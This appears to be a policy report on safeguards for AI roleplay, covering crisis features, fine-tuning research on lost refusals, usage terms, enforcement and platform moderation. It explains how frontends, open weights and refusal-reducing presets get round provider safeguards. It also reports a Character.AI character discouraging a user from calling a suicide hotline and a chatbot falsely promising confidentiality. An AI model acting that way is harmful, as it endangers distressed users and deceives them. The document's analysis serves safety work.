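In principle, a router could fill these gaps. OpenRouter has a feature called Guardrails, but it mostly serves companies that want to control their staff's spending and data. An account owner can cap the budget, restrict which models and providers are used, require that providers keep no data, and detect personal information or attempts to manipulate a model. Guardrails has no setting for self-harm, crisis support or age.

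Owners can write custom filters that search for patterns of letters and words, then remove the matching text or reject the request. These filters examine user messages, but a frontend normally sends the card as a system message, so a filter might catch a word in the user's own writing and miss the same word in the card. Like SillyTavern's word list, the filters also match text regardless of its meaning. The person chatting is usually the one who would have to set them up.

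Providers' filters still work when requests go through OpenRouter. When a request is blocked, OpenRouter returns an error that identifies who declined it and whether the model or a separate filter did so. If the model writes a refusal instead, it comes back as an ordinary reply. A filter can also interrupt a reply partway through, so the user may see part of a scene and then an error. In some configurations, OpenRouter passes a declined request to a different model, which may answer it.

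### What exists only in the provider's app

The safeguards providers have built specifically for vulnerable people depend on things an API lacks, such as a screen the provider controls and an account with a history.

In Claude.ai, for example, a classifier scans conversations for signs of suicidal thoughts. When it finds them, the app displays a banner with local helplines from ThroughLine, which maintains a network of crisis services in more than 170 countries. Anthropic's protocol on suicide and self-harm places this detection in its "consumer facing application". The banner also appears when a user is engaging with fiction that centres on suicide. This is sensible for stories, because the classifier doesn't need to distinguish the user's words from a character's. If it is wrong, the user sees an unnecessary phone number and can continue the story.

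Claude.ai can also offer a digital safety plan, a short personal plan for moments when suicidal thoughts return. Users must confirm that they are 18 or over, and classifiers flag anyone who mentions being younger for staff review. Common Sense Media (2026), a US organisation that reviews media for families, tested the Claude app and website with accounts representing users aged 13 to 17. When the testers signalled self-harm, Claude brought up crisis resources and kept to the subject when they tried to change it. The tests covered the whole app, including its banner, classifier and system prompt, so they can't show how Claude would respond with only its training.

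ChatGPT has more safeguards. It too uses ThroughLine's helplines, and OpenAI's *Crisis Helpline Support in ChatGPT* describes small messages such as "Just checking in" that appear when its systems detect possible distress. The app also suggests a break in very long sessions. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) announced an option for adults to name a friend or relative whom the company may alert. After automated detection, trained reviewers look at the case, aiming to do so in under an hour. The alert contains no chat text. According to heise online's *ChatGPT introduces optional trusted contact for mental health crises*, the feature works only with personal ChatGPT accounts.

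Age prediction is another app feature, which OpenAI introduced for ChatGPT's consumer plans in *Our approach to age prediction* (2026). The signals it uses include how long the account has existed, when the person is active, how they use the app over time and what age they gave, according to the technology news site Thurrott. If the system predicts that someone is under 18, it moves the account to a teenage version. An adult moved by mistake can verify their age through an outside company. By August 2026 the system had not yet reached the EU, according to the technology site Notebookcheck.

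The teenage version of ChatGPT reduces graphic violence and sexual or romantic roleplay. Parents can also turn off features such as memory and set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable. None of these limits apply in a roleplay frontend, even if it uses an OpenAI model, so a teenager who runs into them can switch to one. The provider receives the text of each request but has no profile of the person typing. When a platform sends all its users' requests through one account, the provider sees many people's activity combined.

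### One disclosure, four routes

A user writing a sea story with a fictional captain might say, between two lines of dialogue, that she has been thinking about killing herself, and that she means herself and not the character. What happens next depends on how her message reaches the model.

Suppose first that she is writing the story in Claude.ai. Claude is trained to respond with care and suggest human support, and Anthropic's system prompt adds guidance on sensitive conversations. Separately, the classifier can trigger the banner, which gives her someone to call or text in her country. The banner could still appear if Claude misjudged her message and answered as the captain.

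In the second case, she uses SillyTavern and reaches Claude with her own API key. The model weights are the same, and because her message is explicit, Claude will most likely drop the role and give her a helpline. But a sentence calling the chat fictional and a character card about a captain replace the guidance in Anthropic's system prompt, and no banner appears. Claude also has to guess which country's number to give unless the text mentions where she lives. If she had expressed her feelings through a grieving sailor, Claude's reading of the scene would be the only safeguard left, whereas in the app the theme alone could have triggered the banner.

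The third route uses an open-weight model, perhaps one of DeepSeek's, on another company's servers. If the host runs the original weights, the model responds as its developer trained it to. But the developer never receives the request, so any filter or monitoring in its own API has no effect. The host may run a classifier, but users don't have to choose a host that does, and OpenRouter's Guardrails wouldn't add a self-harm classifier. Any helpline number the user gets will come from the model's reply.

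On the fourth route, a roleplay fine-tune runs on her own computer, and nobody else receives the message. That privacy may make it easier for her to be honest, and no company will suspend her account over a dark story. But no second system checks the model's replies, so her safety depends entirely on how much of the original training survived the fine-tuning. The captain might ask whether she is all right, or he might reply with a speech about how peaceful the sea is at night.

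| Safeguard | Provider's own app | Same model by API in a frontend | Open-weight model on a third-party host | Roleplay fine-tune at home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful material missing from the training data | Yes, if the developer removed it | Same | Same | Same, unless fine-tuning put it back |
| Trained response to distress | Yes | Yes, but the card and chat history may weaken it | Depends on the developer's training | Weaker by an unknown amount |
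| Provider's own instructions to the model | Yes | Rarely | No | No |
| Fixed API protections, such as those for child safety | Yes | Yes | Only if the host has its own | No |
| Self-harm classifier | Yes | Only if the frontend uses one | Only if the frontend or host uses one | Only if the user installs one |
| Account monitoring | Yes | Yes, mostly for other harms | Up to the host and router | No |
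| Crisis banner with local helplines | Yes | No | No | No |
| Age checks or age prediction | Yes | No | No | No |
| Break reminders, parental controls, trusted contact | In ChatGPT | No | No | No |

The "No" entries describe only what the provider supplies, and a frontend's developers could build their own versions. Some parts are free. For example, OpenAI publishes gpt-oss-safeguard, an open-weight classifier, along with written policies on teenage safety that developers can use with it. A home user could run such a classifier alongside the roleplay model if the computer had enough memory. A crisis banner would need only a classifier's score to trigger it and a list of helplines to display.

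### Why roleplay training weakens refusals

Fine-tuning a model to play a more convincing pirate can unintentionally make it more willing to help with fraud, because the same weights produce both the pirate's accent and the refusal to help a fraudster. Fine-tuning adjusts those weights to make the example answers more probable. If the examples always stay in character and never decline anything, nothing in the process rewards the model for keeping its refusals. Zhao and colleagues cite earlier studies in which even harmless training data weakened refusals.

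Researchers measured how roleplay training affects refusals by training 95 separate versions of LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct, each on one character from RoleBench, a public collection of roleplay examples. The characters ranged from Stephen Hawking to Freddy Krueger. The researchers gave the models AdvBench, a standard set of 520 harmful requests unrelated to the characters, and had GPT-4o judge which answers were refusals. The original model refused 98.46% of the requests, while the roleplay models refused 74.78% on average. The original therefore answered about 8 of the 520 requests, and the average roleplay model answered about 131.

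The characters differed enormously.

| Character | Harmful requests refused after training |
|---|---|
| Queen Catherine | 94.0% |
| Stephen Hawking | 88.9% |
| Gaston, the villain of *Beauty and the Beast* | 44.7% |
| Freddy Krueger | 23.5% |

This pattern matters for roleplay because users like characters such as the typical romantic lead on Character.AI, who is closer to Gaston than to Hawking. However, most public fine-tunes are trained on many characters, so their loss could be nearer the average than these extremes. The loss also depends on the base model. In a comparison using ten characters and three sets of harmful requests, LLaMA lost 22 percentage points and Google's Gemma only 7.

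Zhao and colleagues also tried to prevent the loss. Their method starts by finding the risky examples in the training data. They give the original model two different system prompts, one describing the character and one that also contains unsafe guidelines. For each example, with request *x* and answer *y*, they calculate how much each prompt raises the probability of the answer:

*s*_role = log [ *p*_role(*y* | *x*) / *p*_original(*y* | *x*) ]

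*s*_unsafe = log [ *p*_unsafe(*y* | *x*) / *p*_original(*y* | *x*) ]

The researchers count an example as risky if *s*_unsafe is larger, which means the answer fits an unsafe model better than it fits the character. About 41% of Gaston's examples counted as risky, compared with 20% of Hawking's. Gaston's risky lines tended to be more abrasive and exaggerated than the rest.

Training then minimises *L* = *L*_CE + λ*L*_KL. The first term pushes the model to imitate the character on all the examples. The second penalises it for drifting from the original model's answers on the risky examples, and λ sets the weight of that penalty.

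| Model | Original refusal rate | After ordinary roleplay training | After safety-aware training |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3-8B | 95.1% | 73.0% | 87.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 94.3% | 81.3% | 92.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 98.1% | 91.4% | 95.2% |

The roleplay scores hardly changed, so a fine-tuner would give up little by using the method. But those scores mostly measure overlap with reference answers, and readers of a romance might notice differences that the scores don't measure. An additional test on LLaMA suggests that hobbyists could get much of the benefit without carefully selecting examples. Applying the penalty to randomly chosen examples still raised the refusal rate to 82.9%, achieving about 70% of the full method's improvement, but lowered the roleplay score somewhat.

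None of the models had more than 9 billion parameters, so the figures may not hold for the much larger models that many roleplayers use online. The experiment also counts refusals, whereas the user in the sea story needs the model to notice that she is serious and respond kindly. Fine-tuning that reduces refusals could plausibly make that response less likely too, but somebody would have to test this.

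The loss in this experiment was accidental, but people can also remove refusal training from open weights on purpose, and fine-tuners publish the resulting models. Once the weights are public, the developer can't prevent this or recall the copies.

### Leaving material out of the training data

Refusal training teaches a model not to share something it knows. A developer can instead remove the material from the training data, so that the model has less to share. This has a clear advantage for open weights, because stripping out the refusals does not restore the missing knowledge. To add it, someone would need the material and the means to train the model on it. They could also paste some of the material into the prompt, where a capable model may be able to use it.

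Harmful material is harder to remove when it overlaps with knowledge the model needs for ordinary work. A model that can write and debug programs, for example, already has much of the knowledge needed for hacking.

The same problem is worse in fiction. Most harm in a roleplay chat comes from how the model responds to a particular person, and requires no rare knowledge. A model needs only common words and a sense of what the scene calls for to tell a desperate user that death would be peaceful. If a developer removed everything about suicide from the training data, it would lose *Anna Karenina* and much writing by people who recovered. It would also lose the examples from which a model learns to recognise someone in danger, so the sea captain might be unable to encourage the user but might also fail to understand that she is at risk.

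Removing material from training data makes more sense for self-harm instructions. OpenAI's classifier already separates these from statements of intent, and a developer could filter training data in a similar way, removing detailed methods but keeping fiction, advice on how to help and writing about grief. The filter would have to be very thorough, because such details can be brief and appear in news reports, novels and medical texts.

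Sexual content involving minors is a harder case. A developer can and should remove such material from the training data, but a model trained on adult sexual content and ordinary descriptions of children may still be able to combine the two. Removing all sexual content would reduce that risk, but many adult roleplayers wouldn't want the resulting model. Someone could then restore adult content by fine-tuning the model on easily found stories, and the developer couldn't control what else it learned from them.

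## What API terms and model licences demand, and how they are enforced

A model provider also sets written rules for using its models and can close the account of anyone who breaks them. These rules cover much that no filter checks for. But a contract binds only those who have agreed to it, which may not include the company that runs the roleplay website.

### What the rules cover

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) took effect on 20 November. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* took effect on 12 November, according to ConductAtlas, a website that tracks changes to companies' terms. OpenRouter's *Terms of Service* (2026) date from 31 August.

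| | OpenAI | Anthropic | OpenRouter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content between adults | No general ban | Bans it, including "erotic chats" | Leaves it to the model's own terms |
| Sexual content involving minors | Bans it | Bans it, in fiction and roleplay too | Bans illegal content; may screen for known abuse material |
| Self-harm | Bans promoting or facilitating it | Also bans glamorising it | Leaves it to the model's own terms |
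| Companion products | No specific rule | No specific rule | No specific rule |
| Telling users they are talking to an AI | No general rule, but bans deceit and impersonation | Requires it in every consumer chatbot | No specific rule |
| Users under 18 | Need a parent's consent | Products for them must meet extra guidelines | May not use the service |

The companies' rules differ most on sexual content. Anthropic bans depictions of sex acts, even between adults in fiction. OpenAI bans sexual violence and non-consensual intimate content, but not sex in general. It doesn't specify whether "sexual violence" covers invented characters, so it is unclear whether darker mafia romances are allowed. Google's December 2024 policy on prohibited uses of generative AI bars content made for pornography or sexual gratification, but allows for exceptions on artistic grounds.

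The rules on minors leave much less room for argument. Anthropic bans sexualising anyone under 18 "including in fictional settings or via roleplay with the model", so the ban covers invented characters. OpenAI also bans sexualising children, and separately bans "underaged sexual or violent roleplay". The second ban is harder to interpret, but it appears in a list about teenagers' use of OpenAI's products, which suggests that "underaged" describes the user. If so, a fifteen-year-old who roleplays a sword fight may be breaking the rule, depending on what counts as violent. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Releases Prompt-Based Safety Policies For Teens* (2026) lists romantic or violent roleplay among the six subjects of OpenAI's sample policies on teenage safety, which the company offers developers only as a starting point.

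The rules on self-harm prohibit encouraging it or giving practical help with it. They allow a tragedy in which a character kills himself, although Anthropic might object if the story glamorized his death. Neither company's usage policy requires a frontend to show a helpline or run a self-harm classifier.

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has a rule specifically for companion characters, but some of their general rules apply. OpenAI forbids developers to state or imply that an AI holds professional credentials. A character who claims to be a licensed psychologist seems to break this rule, and OpenAI makes no exception for fiction. Anthropic bans products that use deceptive techniques intended to cause emotional harm. It also requires every consumer chatbot to tell people that they are talking to an AI, either at the start of each session or somewhere in the interface. A small label above the chat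 is enough, and the character can still claim to be human, because Anthropic exempts clearly disclosed fiction from its ban on passing an AI off as a human.

Anthropic's November version also bans "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior toward our models". Business Standard reported in *Can AI 'feel' pain?* (October 2026) that the ban applies only in extreme cases and doesn't cover ordinary frustration, dark creative themes or research. It therefore allows the cruelty common in roleplay, such as tormenting a captured spy for several chapters, but not cruelty to the model itself. The two can look much the same in a chat log because the model writes the spy's lines.

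### Where OpenAI's adult mode stands

OpenAI's rules allow some fiction that ChatGPT still refuses to write. In October 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that adults would be able to have erotic conversations with ChatGPT, and he defended the plan against critics, as Quiroz-Gutierrez reported in *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn’t the ‘moral police of the world’* (2025). The company scheduled this "adult mode" for December 2025, then postponed it to early 2026. In March 2026 it shelved the plan indefinitely, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026), which draws on *Financial Times* reporting.

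Part of the trouble was technical, because OpenAI had trained its models to avoid sexual content and engineers found it hard to make them produce it reliably. When the training data included sexual material, the models also wrote scenes of incest and bestiality, which were difficult to filter out. Hobbyists who fine-tune a model on erotic stories presumably have the same problem and far fewer people to check the results.

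OpenAI also planned to rely on age prediction, which misclassified about one user in ten in internal tests. The Next Web doesn't say how many of those errors were teenagers mistaken for adults, the only kind that would have exposed minors to erotica. Advisers worried about unhealthy attachment to the chatbot, and some investors thought the potential profit was too small to justify the risk to OpenAI's reputation.

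OpenAI's adult mode still had no launch date in September 2026, according to *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026), an article in the Brazilian newspaper Crítica. OpenAI's *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026), the company's summary of its latest changes, doesn't mention adult content. Adult mode was planned as a ChatGPT feature, so even if it launches, OpenAI would have to decide separately how its models behave in outside frontends.

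### Whose contract it is

In set-up A, where the platform chooses and pays for the model, the platform is the provider's customer. OpenAI makes each API customer responsible for everything people do through the customer's application, and forbids it to let minors use the service without a parent's consent. If users of a roleplay website write forbidden scenes, OpenAI can hold the website to account without knowing who they are. Anthropic's policy also covers the end users of products built on Claude, but most of them have probably never read it, so in practice the policy depends on Anthropic's power over the platform.

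OpenAI's advice to developers on policing their users goes beyond these duties. Its *Build with child safety in mind* recommends warning people who try to obtain abuse material and contacting emergency services if a child is in immediate danger. For products that handle uploads, it suggests hash matching, which compares files with known abuse images. Hash matching is little help with a scene that a model has just written, because there is no earlier copy to match. OpenAI's *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse*, published on 16 November 2026, announced a new detection tool and more guidance for developers.

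In set-up B, the user supplies the API key and is the customer. Someone who connects Janitor AI to Claude through OpenRouter has accepted OpenRouter's terms and, through them, Anthropic's. Janitor AI may have no contract with either company covering that chat. OpenRouter treats an outside tool as a matter solely between the user and the tool's supplier.

OpenRouter's terms put nearly all of the responsibility on the account holder, who must find and read each model's terms before using it and is "solely responsible" for any violation. OpenRouter may cut off a user's access if a provider asks it to, and the user must then take the matter up with the provider. The user also agrees to cover OpenRouter's costs from legal claims connected with their use of the service. OpenRouter generally limits its own liability to $100 or what the user paid in the previous twelve months, whichever is greater.

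Users who accept these terms may know little about what they contain. JanitorAI's *The Absolute Beginner's Guide to Using a Proxy with Janitor Part Two* directs users to DeepSeek, Gemini, Claude and the host Chutes. It praises Claude Sonnet as "good at slow-burn romance" but never mentions that Anthropic bans erotic chats. A reader who follows the guide could lose their account if the roleplay becomes erotic.

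Until 31 August 2026, OpenRouter accepted users from the age of 13 if they had a parent's permission. It then raised the minimum age to 18 and removed the exception for parental permission, according to ConductAtlas' *OpenRouter Terms of Service* (2026). A sixteen-year-old who signed up with a parent's permission in July is no longer allowed to use the account. By agreeing to the terms, users declare that they are adults and promise not to falsify their age. This gives OpenRouter grounds to close a teenager's account, but does little to help it identify teenagers.

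OpenAI's agreement also forbids customers to buy, sell or transfer API keys, which is awkward for set-up B. Someone who pastes a key into a platform's settings gives the platform a copy, or at least lets it use the key. OpenAI may not regard this as a transfer, since the user keeps the account and pays the bill, but users could reasonably worry that it does.

In set-up C, the model runs on the user's own hardware, so there is no API customer and only the model's licence applies. When SillyTavern connects to a remote model instead, the user is the customer, as in set-up B. SillyTavern's developers are not party to the user's contract with the provider, which would have no developer account to suspend if it objected to how people used the program.

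| Arrangement | The provider's customer | What the provider can do after a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Platform supplies the model (A) | Platform | Cut off the platform, and with it every user |
| User's key on a hosted platform (B) | User, directly or through a router | Cut off that user |
| SillyTavern with a remote model | User, directly or through a router | Cut off that user |
| Model on the user's computer (C) | Nobody | Rely on the licence, if it has any rules on use |

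Since 20 November, OpenAI has required anyone who runs a "model-access intermediary platform" to get its approval in advance. The term clearly covers routers and would also cover a reverse proxy that resells access to OpenAI's models. An application doesn't need approval merely because it uses the models to power its own features, so an ordinary character website is probably outside the rule. The rule is less clear for a website that lets users choose among OpenAI models and charges them by the message. Anthropic prohibits reselling or proxying Claude through unauthorised means.

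### What an open-weight licence can require

A model's licence sets the conditions for using and copying its weights. Some licences restrict what people may do with the model, while others have few terms about use.

Meta's Llama 3 licence incorporates an acceptable use policy that applies to everyone who uses the model, including companies that host it and hobbyists who run it at home. The policy bans the exploitation of children and the promotion of self-harm. It also forbids users to present the model's output as human-written and requires them to tell end users about known dangers of their system. It doesn't ban adult fiction in general, but it requires users to carry out any age checks mandated by law for obscene material. Fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals but doesn't remove the licence, so anyone who used the 95 roleplay models that Zhao and colleagues derived from Llama 3 would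 still have to follow Meta's policy.

The MIT and Apache 2.0 licences, which were written for ordinary software, have no acceptable use policy. The MIT licence lets people use, change, share and sell the work if they include the copyright notice and licence text with copies. Apache 2.0 adds a patent licence and requires people who distribute changed files to mark the changes. DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT licence, and Mistral has released many of its smaller models under Apache 2.0. A company could host R1 for erotic roleplay without checking users' ages or telling them they are talking to an AI, and DeepSeek would have no claim under the licence. The law would still apply, as would any terms the host set for its own customers.

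| | Llama 3 licence | MIT | Apache 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules about content or use | Yes, in a separate policy | None | None |
| Does the user have to disclose that output comes from an AI? | Users may not pass it off as human | No | No |
| Main duties when sharing a copy | Include the licence and credit Meta | Include the notice and licence | Include the licence and notices, and mark changed files |

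A fine-tune often comes with a model card, a page unrelated to a character card that describes how the maker trained the model and what it is for. If the maker writes there that the model isn't suitable for minors, that is useful advice but usually not binding. Stanford CRFM's *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) explains that model cards are not enforceable contracts and that licences seldom refer to them.

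Even a strict licence is hard to enforce. An API provider can monitor requests and refuse further ones, but Meta receives no requests from someone running Llama on a gaming computer. Meta can end that person's right to use the model, but the file will keep working. It has more power over a large host, which is easier to find and has a business to lose. For the privately run models in set-up C, the licence depends mostly on users' willingness to follow it.

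### How providers have enforced their rules

The best-known early dispute involved *AI Dungeon*, which its developer, Latitude, ran on OpenAI's GPT-3. In the usual account, OpenAI pressed Latitude in 2021 to stop players from generating sexual stories about children, and Latitude introduced a filter. Players complained that the filter flagged innocent stories and that moderators could read the private stories it flagged. These complaints don't establish how often the filter was wrong, but they illustrate how a developer rushing to enforce a provider's narrow rule can expose the private stories of players who never broke it.

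OpenAI once had unusual power over its customers. According to the history at the end of its usage policies, it set requirements for applications case by case in 2021, and until October 2022 developers had to wait for its approval. In November 2022 it stopped requiring developers to register their applications and relied instead on automated and manual monitoring. A roleplay platform could then start using OpenAI's models before anyone at the company had looked at it. The new rule for intermediaries brings back advance approval, but only for companies that pass on access to the models.

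The Janitor AI case followed in July 2023, and the evidence for it is weak. According to Plisio, the main source, OpenAI cut the site off and the founder replaced OpenAI's models with an in-house one. Some accounts add that OpenAI sent a cease-and-desist letter. That would make sense if users were connecting through their own OpenAI accounts, because closing one account would not have stopped the whole site. Without the letter's text, it is hard to tell which rule OpenAI invoked or whether it gave the site a chance to comply.

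If Plisio is right about the order of events, OpenAI's action left the site running on a model whose behaviour the site's founder controlled. Responsibility became clearer, because one company now ran both the site and its default model. But those chats no longer had whatever restraint OpenAI's training had provided.

Comparable disputes over roleplay from 2025 and 2026 are hard to find. The enforcement Anthropic's customers noticed most in early 2026 concerned how they paid for access. On 9 January, Anthropic began to block outside tools that posed as Claude Code, its coding program, according to AI Hackers, a website for developers. In February it revised its consumer terms to bar people from using a Claude subscription to log in to outside tools, according to The AI Report's *Anthropic Clarifies Terms for Third-Party AI Agents, Impacting OpenClaw Users*. They can still connect those tools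 with an API key. OpenClaw is an agent that runs tasks on a user's computer, but the same rule would apply to a roleplayer who tried to use SillyTavern on a flat-rate subscription.

Few enforcement cases are public, but providers may still act against roleplayers. Anthropic can warn users, slow their access, or suspend or close their accounts, and OpenAI lets users appeal its decisions. All of this can happen without a public record. With "bring your own key", a ban affects one person, who may just complain on Reddit and open an account elsewhere.

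OpenRouter adds its own rule against "red teaming", which it defines to include jailbreaking and other attempts to make a model break its terms. Researchers can apply for permission. OpenRouter warns that providers are likely to end a user's access over unauthorised attempts. A user who imports a roleplay preset with text meant to reduce refusals may be breaking this rule without knowing it.

### Whether enforcement reduces harm or moves it

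Critics of strict enforcement argue that it mostly moves users to other models. A user who loses access to Claude may continue roleplaying with a model that refuses less and that nobody monitors. Whether this makes matters worse depends on how many users switch and how much riskier the new model is.

Suppose *h* is the chance that a user comes to harm on the guarded model, *g* is the chance on the less guarded one, and *m* is the share of banned users who move there. If the others stop roleplaying and come to no harm, the bans reduce total harm only when

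*m* × *g* < *h*, or equivalently *m* < *h* / *g*.

If the less guarded model is three times as dangerous, the bans help only when fewer than a third of users move to it. The gap could be much larger, since the average roleplay version of Llama in the experiment by Zhao and colleagues answered about 16 times as many harmful requests as the original. If harm rose in proportion, the bans would do more harm than good once more than about 6% of users moved. This is an extreme case, because most harm in roleplay doesn't come from answering requests like those in the test. The calculation also treats all users alike, but the people a provider bans may be the ones most determined to continue.

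Unlike banning individuals, cutting off a whole platform moves everyone who stays to whatever model the platform adopts next, including people who never broke a rule and may not notice the change. *m* is then close to 1, and harm falls only if the new model is at least as safe as the old one or if many people leave. This is the strongest reason to doubt that OpenAI's reported action against Janitor AI protected the site's users.

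Users can easily switch models. JanitorAI's second guide describes the strengths of more than half a dozen models, gives instructions for three paid services, and encourages users to try the same character on different models.

The OpenRouter data give the displacement argument limited support. Closed models lost a large share of roleplay traffic to open ones during 2025, which is consistent with people leaving stricter providers. But Aubakirova and colleagues also found that use of open models in general jumped when developers released strong new ones, and they describe a user base eager to experiment. People may therefore have moved for better writing or lower prices, not because of providers' restrictions. The study's data by type of use begin only in May 2025, so they can't show what happened after the disputes of 2021 and 2023, and they leave out models run at home.

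A better test would follow the same people before and after a provider tightened its rules, and compare them with users of a provider that kept its rules the same. It would need to record where people went and how the new model responded when they were in distress. OpenRouter could do part of this with the records of users who agreed, because it can see when an account switches models, but it couldn't follow anyone to another service.

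The objection that users can switch to another model is also weaker against some rules than others. OpenAI and Anthropic report apparent child abuse material to outside authorities, and US law requires OpenRouter to do so as well. A report can lead to an investigation of the user, which switching models doesn't stop. A provider may also refuse to let its model sexualise a child because doing so is wrong, even if other models would produce the same content.

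The case for cutting people off is weaker when the danger is to the users themselves, as with self-harm or a growing dependence on a character, because they may lose a model that responds fairly well to distress and end up with one that doesn't. For hosted platforms in set-up A, a provider could instead require a self-harm classifier and a visible helpline, and cut off only platforms that refused. The *AI Dungeon* case suggests that a developer will add a safeguard to keep its model, but also that a rushed one can be clumsy and intrusive. With "bring your own key", the provider has no agreement with the frontend that could include this requirement. It could require users to choose a frontend with these features, but it would then have to identify the frontend behind each request, and SillyTavern's users can change the code.

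## How platforms screen characters, chats and users' ages

A company that runs a roleplay website can do more to protect its users than a model provider can, because it stores the character cards, handles every message and decides who may open an account. It can screen cards when authors publish them, screen messages during chats, and check users' ages.

### What a platform can check on a card

JanitorAI publishes unusually detailed rules for cards. The rules also cover personas, lorebooks, images, comments and public chats, according to its *Content Guidelines Glossary*. Dark stories are welcome within limits, and JanitorAI's *Characters & Personas* summarises some of these limits.

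| Theme | Allowed | Not allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Suicide | Characters with suicidal thoughts or past attempts, in a serious story | Encouraging it; pictures of attempts |
| Torture | As part of the plot or a character's past | Making it glamorous or desirable |
| Family | Stories about family life | Romance or sex between blood relatives |
| Real tragedies | Critical treatment | Celebrating, parodying or re-enacting them |

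Authors must label some of these themes "Dead Dove", a fan-fiction term for a story that contains exactly the disturbing things its warnings list. They must also add specific content warnings. Labels help readers find or avoid such stories, but they depend on authors to describe their work honestly.

The strictest rules concern age. JanitorAI's *Minor Related Content* requires every character to be an adult, even in a story with no sex or romance. Children may appear only in the background, such as in a mention that the user has a ten-year-old daughter. The author has to state each character's age in the personality or scenario field. An age in the title, tags or greeting doesn't count, because the system may not retain it.

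A stated age on a character card isn't enough if the picture looks younger or the text contradicts it, for instance by giving the character a legal guardian. Moderators ignore the stated age and judge how old the character seems overall. A program can easily check whether a card contains an age, but this judgment is harder, and two moderators may well disagree about a short, shy nineteen-year-old.

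Janitor AI also permanently bans anyone who uses a persona under 18. This fits a site meant only for adults, but it gives teenagers already on the site a reason to write a false adult age in their persona, since giving their real age would lose them the account. If they do, the model receives the false age with every request.

Authors who think a moderator has misread their card get little explanation. JanitorAI gives a general reason for each removal but no details, and calls its decisions final. It may remove a card with a contradictory age as "Minor Content" even if the author was only careless. University of Chicago researchers who studied moderation on generative AI platforms recommend more useful feedback, a larger role for users in appeals, and warnings instead of blocks where possible. They also favour publishing lists of banned terms, which would help honest authors but would also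 help others evade moderation.

Software can do part of the screening. Storychat, another character platform, scans text and images and labels adult characters as such if their authors haven't. It hides suspected explicit images and anything that may involve minors until someone has reviewed them. Character.AI uses standard and custom blocklists and also acts on users' reports, according to a company statement in TechRadar's *Why your favorite fictional AI friends are vanishing from Character.AI*. It also screens pictures; ConductAtlas captured a notice that a character's avatar had been rejected for violating the safety policy.

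Small platforms can use outside tools and support for some of this. Anthropic directs developers to Safer, a product from the child-protection organisation Thorn that combines hash matching with classifiers for new material and signs of grooming. The Tech Coalition, an industry alliance, has a free programme that helps small and medium-sized companies set up child-safety procedures and choose detection tools.

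### What card checks miss

Blocklists work best on banned content that can be identified by name. Futurism reported that characters from Harry Potter, *Game of Thrones* and *Looney Tunes* disappeared when Character.AI removed a group of characters for violating copyright law or its own policies. Some had millions of chats.

Characters devoted to suicide proved harder to screen out. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *We Investigated Character.AI and Found a Horror Show. Now It's Bankrupt*, recalls finding many of them in late 2024. Their short biographies often advertised skill in "suicide prevention" or "mental health support", but the characters led users into scenes that romanticised suicide. A filter that looks for the word "suicide" can't separate these characters from ones that might help, and a reassuring biography can also mislead a human reviewer. A platform would catch more of them if it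 sent each new character a few standard messages, including one that a user in distress might send, and examined the replies before listing it.

Testing a character can miss problems, because a delayed lorebook entry may activate only after the test ends, and a change of model can alter the character's behaviour without any change to the card. Researchers have trained a model to predict which characters are less safe, which could at least help a platform decide which ones to check first.

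User reports catch some of what gets through, but only if moderators have time to read them. Suppose a site gets 500 reports a day and a moderator needs five minutes to open the card, check the rules and record a decision. Reviewing them all would take nearly 42 hours a day, or about five full-time moderators working every day of the week. With only two, the backlog would grow by about 300 reports a day. Authors can also produce cards much faster than moderators can review them, especially now that a language model can write one in seconds.

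Private cards may escape review. AI Dungeon moderates only what players publish, not private or unlisted adventures made for personal use. This respects people's freedom to write what they like for themselves. But checking a card only at publication protects other people and not its author, who may be the person most at risk from it.

Platforms have even less control over imported files, because they can't remove a card that someone has already downloaded. SillyTavern doesn't check the cards it opens against any list of banned ones. A card that one site has removed can therefore keep working on thousands of home computers, and its author can upload it to another site with looser rules.

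### Screening a conversation

During a chat, a platform can respond to what the user and the character write. Character.AI combines automated tools, human reviewers and limits built into its models, according to ConductAtlas, which captured the company's community guidelines in May 2026. Its software can also block a user's message before the character receives it. The user then sees a notice that the message may not meet the guidelines and wasn't sent.

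That notice may be adequate for an insult, but like Mistral's error messages, it would be a poor response to someone who had described hurting herself. A platform can avoid this by setting a lower threshold for displaying a helpline than for blocking a message.

Platforms also need to check the character's replies. In Harrison Dupré's 2024 tests of Character.AI, a character called "Angel to Dead" took offence when the tester wanted to seek help from humans, and discouraged contact with a suicide hotline. A filter that examined only the tester's messages would have found nothing wrong. A classifier would have had to read both sides of the conversation to recognise that the character was talking someone out of getting help. The tests are two years old and the company has changed its safeguards since, so they are better evidence of what can go wrong than of how Character.AI performs now.

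Human reviewers may understand a scene better than a classifier does, but they can read only a small share of chats. Character.AI has 12 million monthly users, who spend an average of two hours a day there, according to a US Department of Justice court filing reported in *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats* (Smalley, 2026). If a million of them chat on a given day and reviewers read ten times as fast as users write, reading everything would take 200,000 hours, or 25,000 people working eight-hour shifts. In practice, reviewers can read only what a classifier or another user has flagged, so they can't correct for cases that go unflagged.

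### Monitoring and privacy

People tell characters things they wouldn't tell another person, partly because they think nobody else is listening. According to the same court filing, a Character.AI chatbot encouraged this belief. When asked whether a conversation was private, it called itself "a safe, confidential space" and said it wouldn't share anything without permission. The model was probably imitating a kind confidant. It had no control over what the company did with its records, and the filing calls the company's privacy policy "ambiguous" about selling chats.

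The bankruptcy has made this a practical concern. Attorneys general who object to the sale argue that Character.AI had promised users never to sell their data (Constantin, *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say*, 2026). The court has ordered a consumer privacy ombudsman, an independent expert who advises the judge, to review any sale of user accounts or chats (Bot Mutiny, *Character.AI Chat Logs Sale*, 2026).

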